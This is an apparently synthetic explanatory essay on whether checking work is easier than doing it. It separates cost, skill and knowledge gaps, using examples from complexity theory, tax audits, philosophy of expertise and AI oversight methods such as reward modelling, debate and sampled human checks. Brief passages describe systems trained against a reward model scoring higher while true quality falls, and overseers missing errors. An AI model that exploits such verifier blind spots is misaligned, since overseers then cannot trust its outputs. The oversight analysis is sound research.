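# Cost, skill and knowledge: three senses in which checking work can be easier than doing it

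## What it means to say that checking is easier than doing

People who write about supervising AI systems often assume that "verification is easier than generation", meaning that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. The *generator* is the person or system that produces the work, such as an answer, a plan or a program. The *verifier* is the person or system that judges whether the work is good. Some writers call the verifier the checker or, when two AI systems argue a case, the judge. In *oversight* of an AI system, people use the verifier's judgement to decide whether to accept the work, send it back, or train the system to do more of the same.

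AI developers care about this because people now have to judge a lot of work they did not do. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly. By October 2025, their automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. In a talk on the system, Trębacz said the aim was for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

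People also have to judge work that they could not have done. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, points out that AI progress lets systems do harder tasks but doesn't let people reliably evaluate harder tasks. Methods meant to help with this are called *scalable oversight*. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is about reliable supervision even when the task or the model exceeds the human judge's capabilities.

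A verifier's mistakes matter most in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to do whatever the second model scores highly. The user never has to demonstrate the task, so if evaluating is easier than doing, people can train agents for tasks beyond their own ability. But the agent will also learn to repeat whatever the user wrongly approves.

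The slogan has its roots in computer science, in the P versus NP question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, took up the problem of supervision in 2016, when Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system whose actions help an overseer assess it. Leike and colleagues made the slogan an explicit assumption in 2018, and Jan Leike restated it as a general principle in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

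### What "easier" leaves open

The assumption has since entered textbooks. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, teaches that scalable oversight is viable only if verification is easier than generation. Leike and colleagues deliberately left open what "easier" means, writing that it could refer to labour, effort or the number of insights required, or to something like the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory. Labour and computation are costs, while the number of insights is closer to a measure of ability. They did not list facts known to the generator but not to the verifier.

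So anyone who claims that checking is easier than doing should say which resource the verifier needs less of. The usual explanation concerns computation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) says that generation involves a search through a vast space of possibilities and evaluation does not. That is a good reason to expect checking to take less computation, but not to expect an untrained or uninformed verifier to judge correctly.

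The claim also depends on who is checking. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, and the solver and the checker could be the same person. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, yet Wei holds that any layperson can quickly tell whether the site is working. The checker needs less training as well as less time, at least for faults that show on the screen. Wei also notes that anyone with the answer key can check a competition mathematics answer at a glance. Without the key, the same person may have to solve the problem.

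Whether checking is easier also depends on what it is compared with. Wei's example of a task that is harder to check is a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits people in general would take years. This compares checking a diet with merely proposing one, and finding a diet that does benefit people would also take years of trials. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, asks for the second kind of comparison, in which evaluating delegated work takes less effort than doing the work oneself *to a given quality*. Yes-or-no questions are awkward on any comparison, since checking a bare "yes" generally means answering the question. Leike and colleagues grant this exception, though they expect checking to be easier again once the user also asks for an explanation.

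The number of checks can matter as much as the effort each one takes. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that a scientific paper's author structures the argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a paper takes 500 hours to write and five to check, 101 readers who check it will spend 505 hours in total, more than it took to write.

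Reliability is the easiest of these conditions to forget. A verifier that rejects everything lets no bad work through and takes no effort to run. To rule this out, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives proof verifiers the goal of maximizing the probability of rejecting an invalid solution while keeping the probability of rejecting a valid one below some small tolerance. OpenAI's code review team instead accepted that its system would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop reading a reviewer that raises too many. So a check that counts as easy by one team's standard may be worthless by the other's.

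A single error rate can mislead in two further ways. First, the rate may change once a system is trained against the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists soundness, cheapness and robustness under optimization as separate requirements, and cites experiments in which a system trained against a fixed reward model kept earning higher scores while the true quality of its output peaked and then fell. Second, a whole class of verifiers may be unable to detect some errors. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, treats such blind spots as a separate quantity. If one claim in ten is false, and a family of critics cannot detect three in ten of the false ones, then 3 percent of all claims are false and stay undetected, however many critics of that family read them.

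### One test for three senses

A verifier might save three kinds of resources. Cost covers computation, time and money. Skill is expertise or ability. Private information means facts that one party has and the other cannot get by thinking longer or consulting public sources. We can tell which of these a given claim is about by holding two of them equal between generator and verifier, fixing the reliability, and asking whether the verifier can manage with less of the third.

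There is a *cost gap* if a verifier with the same skill and information as the generator needs less computation, time or money than the generator did. Sudoku has a cost gap, but adding two 900-digit numbers, another of Wei's examples, does not, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. There is a *reversed gap* if the verifier needs more of a resource than the generator did. For example, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

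OpenAI's code reviewer is close to a controlled case of the cost gap, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so skill is roughly equal. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different budgets of tokens (the units of text a model processes). They found that it caught a large share of the known serious bugs using a small fraction of the tokens spent writing the code. But the test contained only bugs that people had already confirmed, and performance fell faster at low budgets when the model had written the code than when people had.

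There is a *skill gap* if a verifier with the same time and information as the generator can judge the work correctly with less expertise than the generator needed. The gap can vary between errors in the same text. Gutiérrez notes that some false claims can be spotted because they break a rule of arithmetic or contradict the evidence they cite, while others take essentially the same expertise to catch as to get right. A novice could catch a wrong sum in a medical report but not a wrong diagnosis.

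There is a *knowledge gap* if a verifier with the same time and skill as the generator can judge the work correctly without private information that the generator needed. The clearest example is digital signatures, which an audience member raised at Leike's talk. Producing a signature requires a secret key, but anyone can verify the result. Other tasks may not have such a gap, and greater ability does not make up for missing facts. Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that an agent can have trouble overseeing another agent even if the overseer is smarter.

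In practice, a verifier's success may depend a good deal on what it can see. When the OpenAI team let a GPT-5 reviewer look through the whole code base and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. The model was the same in both conditions, so the gain did not come from a more capable reviewer. But the reviewer could also run code in the second condition, so the gain did not come purely from having more information.

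### Easier and easy

All three gaps are differences between what the verifier needs and what the generator needed. Whether checking is *easy* depends instead on what the verifier has available. If a program takes 1,000 hours to write and 100 to check, checking is ten times easier, but someone with only a free afternoon still couldn't do it. Conversely, checking the sum of two three-digit numbers is easy, but no easier than adding them.

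People on both sides of the argument about AI oversight switch between the claim that checking is easier than doing and the claim that checking is easy. Wentworth denies that checking is generally easy. He suspects that Paul Christiano, a leading defender of the slogan, relies on a somewhat stronger intuition that solutions are easy to verify in some general sense. The commenter who wanted a matched comparison read Christiano as making only the comparative claim.

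The distinction between the ratio and the number of hours matters more as the work gets larger. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, the same ratio as for the 1,000-hour program, then a job of 100,000 hours needs 10,000 hours of checking, or about five years for one full-time reviewer. The ratio is useful to someone deciding whether to delegate a job, but someone who must approve the finished work by Friday needs to know how many hours the checking will take.

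### An accountant checks a tax return

Suppose a self-employed plumber fills in a tax return and gives it to an accountant with the year's receipts and invoices. The plumber is the generator and the accountant is the verifier.

The accountant begins by re-adding the columns. The accountant and whoever first added them can both add and both have the figures, so checking can be easier only by taking less time. Whether it does depends on what it is compared with. Re-adding a column takes as long as adding it did, but far less time than sorting a year of receipts and entering them. With a spreadsheet, re-adding takes seconds.

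The accountant next checks a deduction. The plumber has claimed the full cost of a van, but according to a note in the file, the family uses it at weekends. The accountant has all the relevant facts, and tax law is public, but it takes training to know how much of the cost the law allows. A clerk with the same papers could re-add the columns just as well but wouldn't know how much the plumber can deduct for the van.

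Real examiners differ in this kind of ability. *Tax Gap* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office's review of the tax authorities' estimates of unpaid tax, describes a pilot in which two groups of Internal Revenue Service examiners independently went through the same returns, all from people with incomes above $30 million. The groups generally identified different potential problems.

Now suppose that the plumber did several jobs for cash and wrote none of them down. Neither more time nor a better tax lawyer would help the accountant find the missing income in the return, because it isn't there. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as a bank deposit or a customer's record of the payment. In the IRS estimates that GAO reviewed, taxpayers misreport about 1 percent of income that third parties such as employers report separately, and about 55 percent of income with little or no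 such reporting. Better checking explains only part of that difference, because taxpayers who know that the IRS has the figures also have a reason to be honest. The estimates are also old. The IRS (2024) still based its projections for 2022 largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016.

The IRS estimates that even in full audits, its examiners miss nearly half of all underreporting by individuals. For sole proprietors, a group that includes plumbers, it raised its estimate of unpaid tax from $34 billion to $80 billion a year to allow for what examiners had missed. It based the larger figure on what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, so the adjustment mostly corrects for differences between examiners. GAO notes that the estimate may still be too low if every examiner misses some kinds of underreporting, and unrecorded cash is an obvious candidate.

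The correct arithmetic doesn't help the accountant tell whether the plumber left out cash income. From audits of 2014 and 2015 returns, GAO estimated that about 65 percent of people reporting sole proprietor income understated it, by an average of about $13,500. A return with $13,500 missing can add up as well as an honest one. If correct totals are equally likely whether or not income is missing, finding them should not change the accountant's estimate of the chance of hidden cash. The accountant can ask the plumber whether there was any other income, but the plumber is the person who filled in the return.

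## When checking takes less computation or time

The accountant who re-adds a column with a spreadsheet saves only time. Computer scientists have studied such savings since the early 1970s. They can often prove how much work a check takes, but rarely how much it saves, because someone may find a faster way to do the original job.

### P, NP and certificates

In one puzzle, the task is to decide whether a row of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. Ten switches can be set in 1,024 ways, and each additional switch doubles that number, so nobody could try every setting of a few hundred switches. But anyone given a setting that works can confirm it by going through the list once. The setting is a *certificate* for the answer "yes", meaning extra material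 that comes with an answer and lets a verifier confirm it with little work.

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the number of computing steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, in the same sense, without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P. The switch puzzle, which computer scientists call 3-SAT, is as hard as any problem in NP, because a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every other problem in NP.

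The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. When no setting of the switches works, nobody knows a general way to prove it with a short certificate, and most specialists doubt that one exists. Similarly, an AI system that reports a bug in software can point to the line, but one that reports no bugs usually has no equally short evidence.

A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that every method for 3-SAT is slow on some puzzles, but most puzzles might still be easy. It would also concern how the work grows as puzzles get longer and longer, which may have no bearing on puzzles of a size that anyone cares about. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi made a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. But according to *AI Models Independently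 Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 switches. Nobody will ever write down a puzzle that long, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

In November both companies' models proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for formulas made of additions and multiplications. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). P versus NP itself was still open when Eisele wrote about the result on 5 December (2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*).

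The P versus NP problem concerns only the number of computing steps. Its solver and verifier are both programs, so it doesn't distinguish experts from novices. Both programs also receive the whole problem as input. Even if P ≠ NP, it would take a separate argument to show that a layperson can judge an engineer's bridge or that an auditor can find unrecorded cash.

### The factors of a 270-digit number

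RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. RSA-896 is a challenge number of this kind, 896 bits or 270 decimal digits long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number's two factors, which Weis found with Anthropic's Claude on 19 September 2026. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele puts the computation at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

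A reader can check the result without trusting Weis, Claude or the software, by multiplying the two factors and comparing the product with RSA-896. Each factor has 135 digits, so long multiplication takes 135 × 135 = 18,225 one-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in an instant. The reader can do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

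The gap in work between factoring a number and checking its factors grows with the number's length. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs entirely on GPUs, takes 51 seconds to factor a 100-digit challenge number on a single H100 processor. It needed about 700 hours of H100 time for a 155-digit number, nearly 50,000 times as much. Checking the factors by multiplying them takes less than three times as much work for the longer number as for the shorter one.

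Nobody has proved that factoring must be this slow. A fast method could exist even if P ≠ NP, so the 30 GPU-years measure only the computation Weis's method takes, which may be more than another method would need. Whoever made up the challenge started with the two factors and multiplied them, so they avoided the search because of what they already knew, not because of clever programming.

### Checking a matrix product

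Checking can sometimes take less computation than solving even if P = NP. Multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) is a problem in P, yet checking the product takes much less work than computing it by the usual method. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the product has n² entries, and the usual method takes n multiplications for each entry. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications.

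Suppose someone hands over a table C and claims that it is the product of A and B. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the claim without working out the product:

1. Draw a random list r of n zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, which gives a new list of n numbers.
3. Multiply A by that new list.
4. Multiply C by r, and compare the result with the list from step 3.

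If C is right, the two lists always agree. The check multiplies a table by a list three times, and each time takes n² multiplications, so for n = 1,000 the check takes about three million multiplications.

A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the table C has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), step 3 gives (41, 93) and step 4 gives (41, 94), which exposes the error. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), and C passes. The check detects the error exactly when the second number in r is 1, which happens half the time.

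The same reasoning works for a table of any size. Suppose C has a wrong entry, and every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies that entry's column. Changing this number from 0 to 1 changes the two results by different amounts in the row with the error, so the results can't agree for both values. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose a wrong table.

Twenty checks with fresh lists leave a chance of at most 1 in 2^20, or less than one in a million, that a wrong table passes them all. They take about 60 million multiplications, about a seventeenth of the billion that the school method needs. Strassen's faster method (1969) needs about 280 million for tables of this size, which is less than five times as many as the twenty checks. How much computation checking saves again depends on how good the generator's method is.

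Repeating the check helps only because each list is new. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Someone who checks only the last digit will accept 137 however many times they repeat the check.

The generator also mustn't know the list in advance. In the small case above, a cheat who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. So the verifier needs a little private information, even though the check saves only computation.

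### Wei's examples sorted by what the verifier saves

Freivalds' check of a matrix product takes about as much work as reading the matrices a few times, which is far less than multiplying them. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers saves almost no work. Adding them takes about one step per digit, which is hardly more than reading them, and a verifier has to read them too.

This explains one of the examples in Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei sorts tasks by how long they take to check compared with how long they take to do. But in some of these tasks, the verifier saves something besides time, or gets help that the generator didn't have.

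| Task | Checking compared with doing, according to Wei | What the verifier saves |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | Much faster | Time |
| Answering a question that takes a search of hundreds of websites | Often much faster | Time |
| Building a site like Instagram | Much faster | Time and skill, for faults that show on the screen |
| Solving a competition mathematics problem, with an answer key for the checker | Much faster | Time and skill, thanks to information in the key |
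| Adding two 900-digit numbers | About the same | Nothing |
| Writing some data-processing programs | About the same | Nothing |
| Writing an essay full of factual claims | Can be slower | Nothing, unless the writer passes on the sources |
| Proposing a diet | Years slower | Nothing, since nobody yet knows whether it works |

How long the essay takes to check depends largely on how the writer worked. A writer who looked everything up can pass on the references, and the checker may then need only a few minutes per claim. But if the writer made the claims up, the checker has to do the research the writer skipped. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. That is a fair comparison of false claims with true findings, but it doesn't show that checking careful research takes longer than doing it.

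The diet differs from the previous cases because the facts needed to check it don't exist until someone runs a trial. The person who proposes it isn't hiding anything from the checker.

Wei also describes how people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests for a program. Suppose that reading a program carefully takes two hours, while writing a good set of tests takes 40 hours and running them takes almost no time. The tests save time only if they are used on more than 20 programs that attempt the same task. For a single program, they would take 38 hours longer than reading it. They also cover only the behaviour that their writer thought to test. Some preparation helps only in part. Wei points out that a list of famous players would speed up checking answers to the request "name a Dutch soccer player", but a name that isn't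 on the list would still take work to check.

AI developers have a strong reason to do such work in advance, because training may involve checking a vast number of answers. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei thinks it matters, among other things, that a check takes seconds and that many checks can run at once. One of Wei's examples, a problem of the kind that Google's AlphaEvolve works on, is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can quickly measure any proposed arrangement and confirm that nothing overlaps. It can then rank the arrangements and reward the best one so far, but these checks don't show that a smaller hexagon is impossible.

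### What checking costs in practice

A program can check a sudoku solution by applying the rules. To check most professional work, and much mathematical reasoning, a person or language model has to think it through, which can take a lot of computation or time.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi et al., 2025) compares two ways for a language model to use a fixed amount of computation on reasoning problems. The model can write many solutions and give the most common final answer, or it can write fewer solutions, check each one several times in writing, and choose the solution that does best in the checks. Comparing the methods at the same number of solutions favors checking, because it ignores the computation used by the checks. If a check is as long as a solution, eight solutions with 32 checks each take as much computation as 264 solutions without checks. When Singhi and colleagues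 gave both methods the same total computation, choosing the most common answer did better for most practical amounts. The checking method needed up to eight times as much computation to do as well.

This is consistent with what OpenAI's code reviewer achieved using little computation. Counting answers works when many solutions end in the same number. Two programs for the same task, or two legal briefs, rarely match line for line, so there may be nothing to count. Checking then only has to be useful enough to justify the computation it uses, rather than better than a vote.

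OpenAI's GDPval (2025), a test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, reports how long people took to do the tasks and to grade the results. Experienced professionals took about seven hours per task on average. Graders from the same occupation then compared finished pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour. Because the professionals and graders had similar training, this is mainly evidence of a difference in time rather than skill. But the graders were choosing the better piece, which people can often do without finding out whether either is correct.

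A gap of this size saves less labour than it seems to. Suppose a professional gives each seven-hour task to a model, spends an hour reviewing the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. If the model succeeds half the time, the average task takes one hour plus half of seven, or 4.5 hours. The professional saves only about a third of the time, even though checking is seven times faster than doing the task. If the model succeeds less than one time in seven, delegating takes longer than doing every task by hand. These calculations assume that the review catches every bad result.

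### Rationing the experts

In research, good results are rare, so an expert may spend nearly all the available hours on bad ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study AI filters that reject candidate proofs before an expert sees them. Let p be the share of candidates that are valid, t the share of invalid ones that the filter rejects, and f the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. The number of candidates that an expert must read for each valid one that gets through is then

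1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)).

Nie and colleagues tested several filters built on the same fairly weak language model, each set to reject no more than 5 percent of valid solutions. On competition problems, a filter that polled the model many times rejected 38 percent of invalid solutions. Their own method, OSVerify, rejected 70 percent, and a version with extra training rejected 90 percent. If one candidate in 100 is valid, the expert would read about 65, 32 and 12 candidates to find it with these filters, in that order, compared with 100 without a filter.

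OSVerify splits proof checking into two parts. One part breaks a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists everything that might be wrong with them. The other judges, one at a time, whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. An alleged error is a little like a certificate that the proof is *wrong*, because it gives the verifier one specific thing to confirm. On research-level problems, the same model was much better at telling serious errors from harmless or imaginary ones than at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

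As Nie and colleagues polled the model more often about whole proofs, the share of invalid proofs it rejected rose and then levelled off. If the model had lacked only computation, more polling should have kept helping, so it probably lacked ability too. Compared with polling, the trained filter cut the number of invalid proofs that reached the experts by 83 percent on competition problems but only 41 percent on research problems.

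Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, count the questions that a human judge has to answer. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, something that a program can consult but can't look inside. Suppose an AI system decides whether a company broke the law by making millions of small judgements about its records and going with the majority. A person could make any one of these judgements but not all of them. The AI system answers every small question and proves to the verifier that its verdict follows from those answers. The verifier then picks some of the questions at random and puts them to the person. Before each request, the verifier resets the AI system to an earlier saved state, so the system can't adapt its answers to what the verifier has already asked. As with Freivalds' random list, the check works because a cheat can't predict the random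 choice.

A few questions are enough only if changing a small share of the answers wouldn't change the verdict. A wrong verdict then requires many false answers, and a random sample will probably include one. For example, if more than 5 percent of the answers must be false before the verdict changes, 60 random questions will miss all the false ones less than 5 percent of the time. But a finding of fraud may depend on one forged invoice among 10,000. A single false answer could then reverse the verdict, so the verifier would have to ask about nearly every invoice.

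Guan and colleagues tried the protocol with a small image classifier in place of the person. The verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, while the largest computation would have needed 67 million consultations. The savings in computing time were much smaller. The verifier was faster than the plain computation only when there were more than about seven million questions, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The AI system took some 60 times as long as the plain computation. That could still be worthwhile if a human answer costs dollars and a machine's costs a tiny fraction of a cent.

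*Debate*, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a judge, can handle the forged invoice, because an honest opponent would point to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. They prove that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the right answer, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. The result depends on one of the two systems arguing for the truth, an assumption that Guan and colleagues set out to avoid. Both counts also treat every question as one unit of work, but a judge who has only one question left to answer may still need a specialist to answer it.

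### Who pays, and how often

Guan and colleagues' verifier also has to process a description of the whole computation before it starts checking. It does this only once, however many cases it checks, so the average work per case falls as the number of cases grows. Answer keys and test suites can be reused in the same way, but a human reader has to spend time on each new piece of work.

Work used to be slow to produce, which limited the demand for that attention. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that a plausible scientific paper once took so much time and expertise to produce that the effort screened out much unreliable work. AI has reduced the effort of writing papers far more than the effort of checking them. Even if each check takes no longer than before, the total time needed can exceed the hours that reviewers have.

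Ma suggests moving some of the work back to authors. They would publish each paper with a "blueprint", a map of its claims, evidence and assumptions, so that readers wouldn't each have to reconstruct the argument from prose. The idea comes from mathematicians who break up long proofs this way to prepare them for computer proof checkers. If a blueprint took an author 20 hours and saved each checker two, it would save time overall once more than ten people had checked the paper. But the benefit would go to other people, so authors may not bother unless journals require it.

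Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying can fall. They expect the greatest danger in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys unchecked work on such tasks keeps the profits, while other people bear much of the risk. They also doubt that firms can solve this by having AI systems check each other, since the systems may miss the same errors.

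This is a theoretical model, and its forecast depends on how much expert time each piece of work needs. Nie and colleagues' filters suggest that this time can fall a lot on some problems. But what Catalini and colleagues call the cost of verifying includes more than time. They argue that people learn to judge work by doing junior work first, so a firm that automates its junior jobs will later run short of people who can check senior work. Giving the remaining staff more time wouldn't solve that, because they would never have learned what to look for.

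## When checking needs less expertise

Whether people can judge work they never learned to do depends on how much less skilled a verifier can be than the generator and still reach the right verdict. A strong club player and someone who learned the rules of chess yesterday are both less skilled than a grandmaster. If the club player can judge the grandmaster's analysis, that is very little evidence that the beginner can.

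### Outcomes that anyone can see

The gap between the skill needed to do work and the skill needed to check it is clearest when the work ends in a result anyone can read. A beginner who knows the rules of chess can confirm that a king is in checkmate, even though they could never have found the moves that led there. The beginner needs no extra information, because the final position is on the board.

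Predicting an eclipse takes knowledge of astronomy, but anyone can check the prediction by watching the sky on the day. Checking takes less expertise here partly because the observer has evidence that the astronomer didn't have when making the prediction.

An outcome also shows only whether the work succeeded as a whole. Checkmate proves that White won, but White's twentieth move may have been a mistake that Black failed to punish. A beginner who wants to know whether to copy that move has to ask a stronger player.

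Many outcomes are too late, too rare or too harmful to be a useful check. Suppose that a bridge built to a sound design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year, and one built to a bad design has a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, about 99 percent of the sound bridges and 90 percent of the bad ones will still be standing. If someone initially thought a bridge was equally likely to be sound or bad, ten years without a collapse should make them only about 52 percent confident that it is sound. A collapse would be much stronger evidence, but the harm would already be done. So someone with engineering expertise has to check the calculations before the bridge opens.

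### A novice and two experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two specialists who contradict each other, without first becoming a specialist. He calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the specialists' field and the layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if the layperson can tell. Specialists' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, and a layperson who accepted them all might still be unable to tell whether they support the conclusion.

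Goldman considers five kinds of evidence about the two experts that a novice might use instead: their arguments, other experts' agreement with them, third parties' appraisals of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice who can't follow the arguments can still watch how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick and fluent replies are a poor guide, since a good debater or a well-coached witness can produce them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

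Counting the experts on each side seems easier, but the count can mislead. Suppose an expert would believe some claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Learning that this expert believes the claim doubles the odds that it is true, so a novice who started at 50 percent should move to 67 percent. A second expert of the same quality who looked into the matter separately doubles the odds again, which brings the novice to 80 percent. If the second expert merely repeats whatever the first one believes, the novice should stay at 67 percent. In general, Goldman argues, the agreement of expert Y with expert X counts as extra evidence for a claim H only if

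P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady denies that this principle holds in general. One reason to doubt it is that people often choose whom to follow. If a novice doesn't know how reliable X is, a sensible person's decision to follow X may be informative, even if that person repeats X's views word for word.

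Either way, the novice has to know something about how the experts came to agree. Levy argues that finding this out takes expertise too, because scientists have to rely on each other's results, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on them too much. Novices face the same problem with credentials, whose value depends on who issued them.

Evidence of bias is easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can usually find out who paid for a report, and so has a reason to trust company-sponsored reports less. But sponsorship doesn't show which reports are wrong, and both sides in a dispute may have something to gain.

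Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Only specialists can judge today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning how the predictions work. Repairs can also be evidence, because a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed the fault can hear that the engine now runs. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a success when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. The novice can then also trust the people whom a proven expert has trained or recommends.

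Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out the track records they need. A juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. Levy adds that even a good record may not show what you need to know. If your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. And where a track record is easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. The disputes that last are often about what the outcomes were, such as how many deaths pandemic lockdowns prevented and how many they caused.

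Most of Goldman's evidence concerns the expert rather than the work. A novice can use it to decide whom to believe, but will miss the occasional mistake by a generally reliable expert. Levy concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. Debate between AI systems relies on a skill gap of roughly this kind.

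### Learning to judge without learning to do

Some people who judge specialists know the field without practising it. In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, fluency in the way its members talk about that work. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins and Evans claim it can give an outsider as good a basis for technical judgements as practitioners have. They think peer review and grant assessment would be impossible without it, since reviewers often haven't done the kind of work they are reviewing.

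Collins is their best-documented case. In the 1990s Collins, who is not a physicist, began a long study of the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level LIGO needed, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't, so Collins asked whether the new configuration could bring new sources of noise. Barish agreed that it could, though he regarded such noise as a tedious technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

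Collins didn't win the argument, but found a relevant weakness in it without being able to build a detector. Collins later passed an "imitation game", in which judges compare answers from a real member of a group with answers from someone pretending to be one. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments of this kind. The organisers of Collins's test excluded mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious differences of style. Passing it is good evidence that Collins could talk about the field as physicists do, but the game didn't test whether Collins could pick out a flawed research proposal as reliably as a physicist.

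It had also taken Collins nearly a decade of immersion to get that far. When he later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis, he ended up disagreeing with the physicists, and Collins and Evans called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. So their work supports a skill gap for people who have spent years among practitioners, but much less so for someone who has only read a good popular book. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel that they understand it when they don't.

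### When judging takes the same skill as doing

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that getting something right often takes the same skill as recognising that it is right. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and won't notice when other people do.

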